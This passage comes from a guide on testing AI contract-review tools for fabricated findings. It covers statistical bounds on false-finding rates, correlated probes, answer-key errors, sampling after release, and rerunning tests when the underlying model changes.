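A tool that fabricates nothing in a small test may still fabricate often in use. If its true FAR is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on FAR after a clean test. A tool with a higher FAR would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every probe. The table's last column applies the bound to 1,000 contracts that each lack 28 clauses.

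| Probes with no fabrications | Upper bound on FAR | False findings at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 280 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 28 |

A tool could therefore score perfectly on 300 probes and still produce about 280 false findings in a large review. The upper bound on its fabrication rate rises to about 1.6 percent if it fabricates once in the 300 probes, and to about 2.6 percent if it fabricates three times.

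A buyer comparing two tools needs nearly 600 probes per tool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between FARs of 2 percent and 5 percent.

The formula requires independent probes. Running one question eight times shows how much the answer varies, but it doesn't make eight probes. Thirty questions about one contract aren't fully independent either, because a bad scan or a failed search can spoil many answers at once. If each contract supplies *m* probes and their results have a correlation of *c*, *n* probes are worth about

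*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*c*]

independent ones. With 300 probes from ten contracts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 300/3.9, or 77, and the upper bound after a clean test is about 4 percent instead of 1.

An overall result can also hide fabrication in the field that matters most. Spread over 41 fields, 300 probes give about seven per field, and seven answers without a fabrication about liability caps are compatible with an FAR of 35 percent for caps. A buyer who mainly cares about caps needs 300 different contracts without a cap.

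Errors in the answer key also limit how low an FAR a test can establish. In *VAREX* (2026), a test of extraction from forms, none of 18 models produced a perfect result on 91 of the documents (5 percent), largely because of errors in the answer key. With a median of 11 fields per document, those errors could affect less than 1 percent of all fields. But a test can't establish an FAR below 1 percent if more than 1 percent of the items its key marks as absent are actually in the documents, so a lawyer should re-examine every apparent fabrication before the team counts it.

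### Checks after release

Contracts in use will differ from the test set, so the team has to keep measuring. The most informative check is to sample both kinds of answer. For example, if a tool has looked for a liability cap in 1,000 contracts, a lawyer could read in full 100 contracts where it reported a cap and 100 where it reported none.

| Tool's answer | Contracts | Wrong in a sample of 100 | Estimated wrong in total |
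| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Not found | 600 | 5 | 30 |

About 610 contracts therefore lack a cap (40 + 570), and about 390 have one (360 + 30). The estimated FAR is 40/610, or 6.6 percent, and the false-rejection rate is 30/390, or 7.7 percent. A reviewer who sampled only the "found" answers would learn that a tenth of them are false but could not estimate either rate. Because samples of 100 are small, the true share of "found" answers that are false could be from roughly 6 to 17 percent.

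To avoid automation bias, the lawyer should fill in the field before seeing the tool's answer. Since each sampled contract needs a full reading anyway, the lawyer can check the other fields at the same time.

Between samples, software can track how often the tool fills in each field. If a tool normally reports a renewal clause in 30 percent of contracts, the rate in a batch of 500 similar contracts should nearly always be between 24 and 36 percent. A jump to 40 percent may mean the tool has started inventing clauses, or that the new contracts come from a different template. This check won't detect fabrication that has occurred at the same rate since the first day.

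Repeated values are another warning sign that software can detect. A simple count would have flagged the 1,100 Veterans Affairs contracts that the tool valued at exactly $34 million each.

The team should rerun its probes whenever the model, prompt or schema changes, even if the change looks like an improvement. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same models and documents, but passed the schema through the providers' structured output features instead of the prompt. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent, while GPT-5.2's rate on research papers rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid output 62 percent of the time when it was in the prompt.

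A buyer may not know when a tool's vendor changes the model. The buyer can ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes, ask for the model's version in every output record, and run the probes on a schedule.

Each round of testing should include some new probes. If developers keep adjusting a prompt until the tool passes a fixed set of probes, its score on that set will overstate how well it handles other contracts. Roig's method avoids this by generating new documents and questions from new random values. A team that works with real contracts can delete a different clause from a different contract each round.
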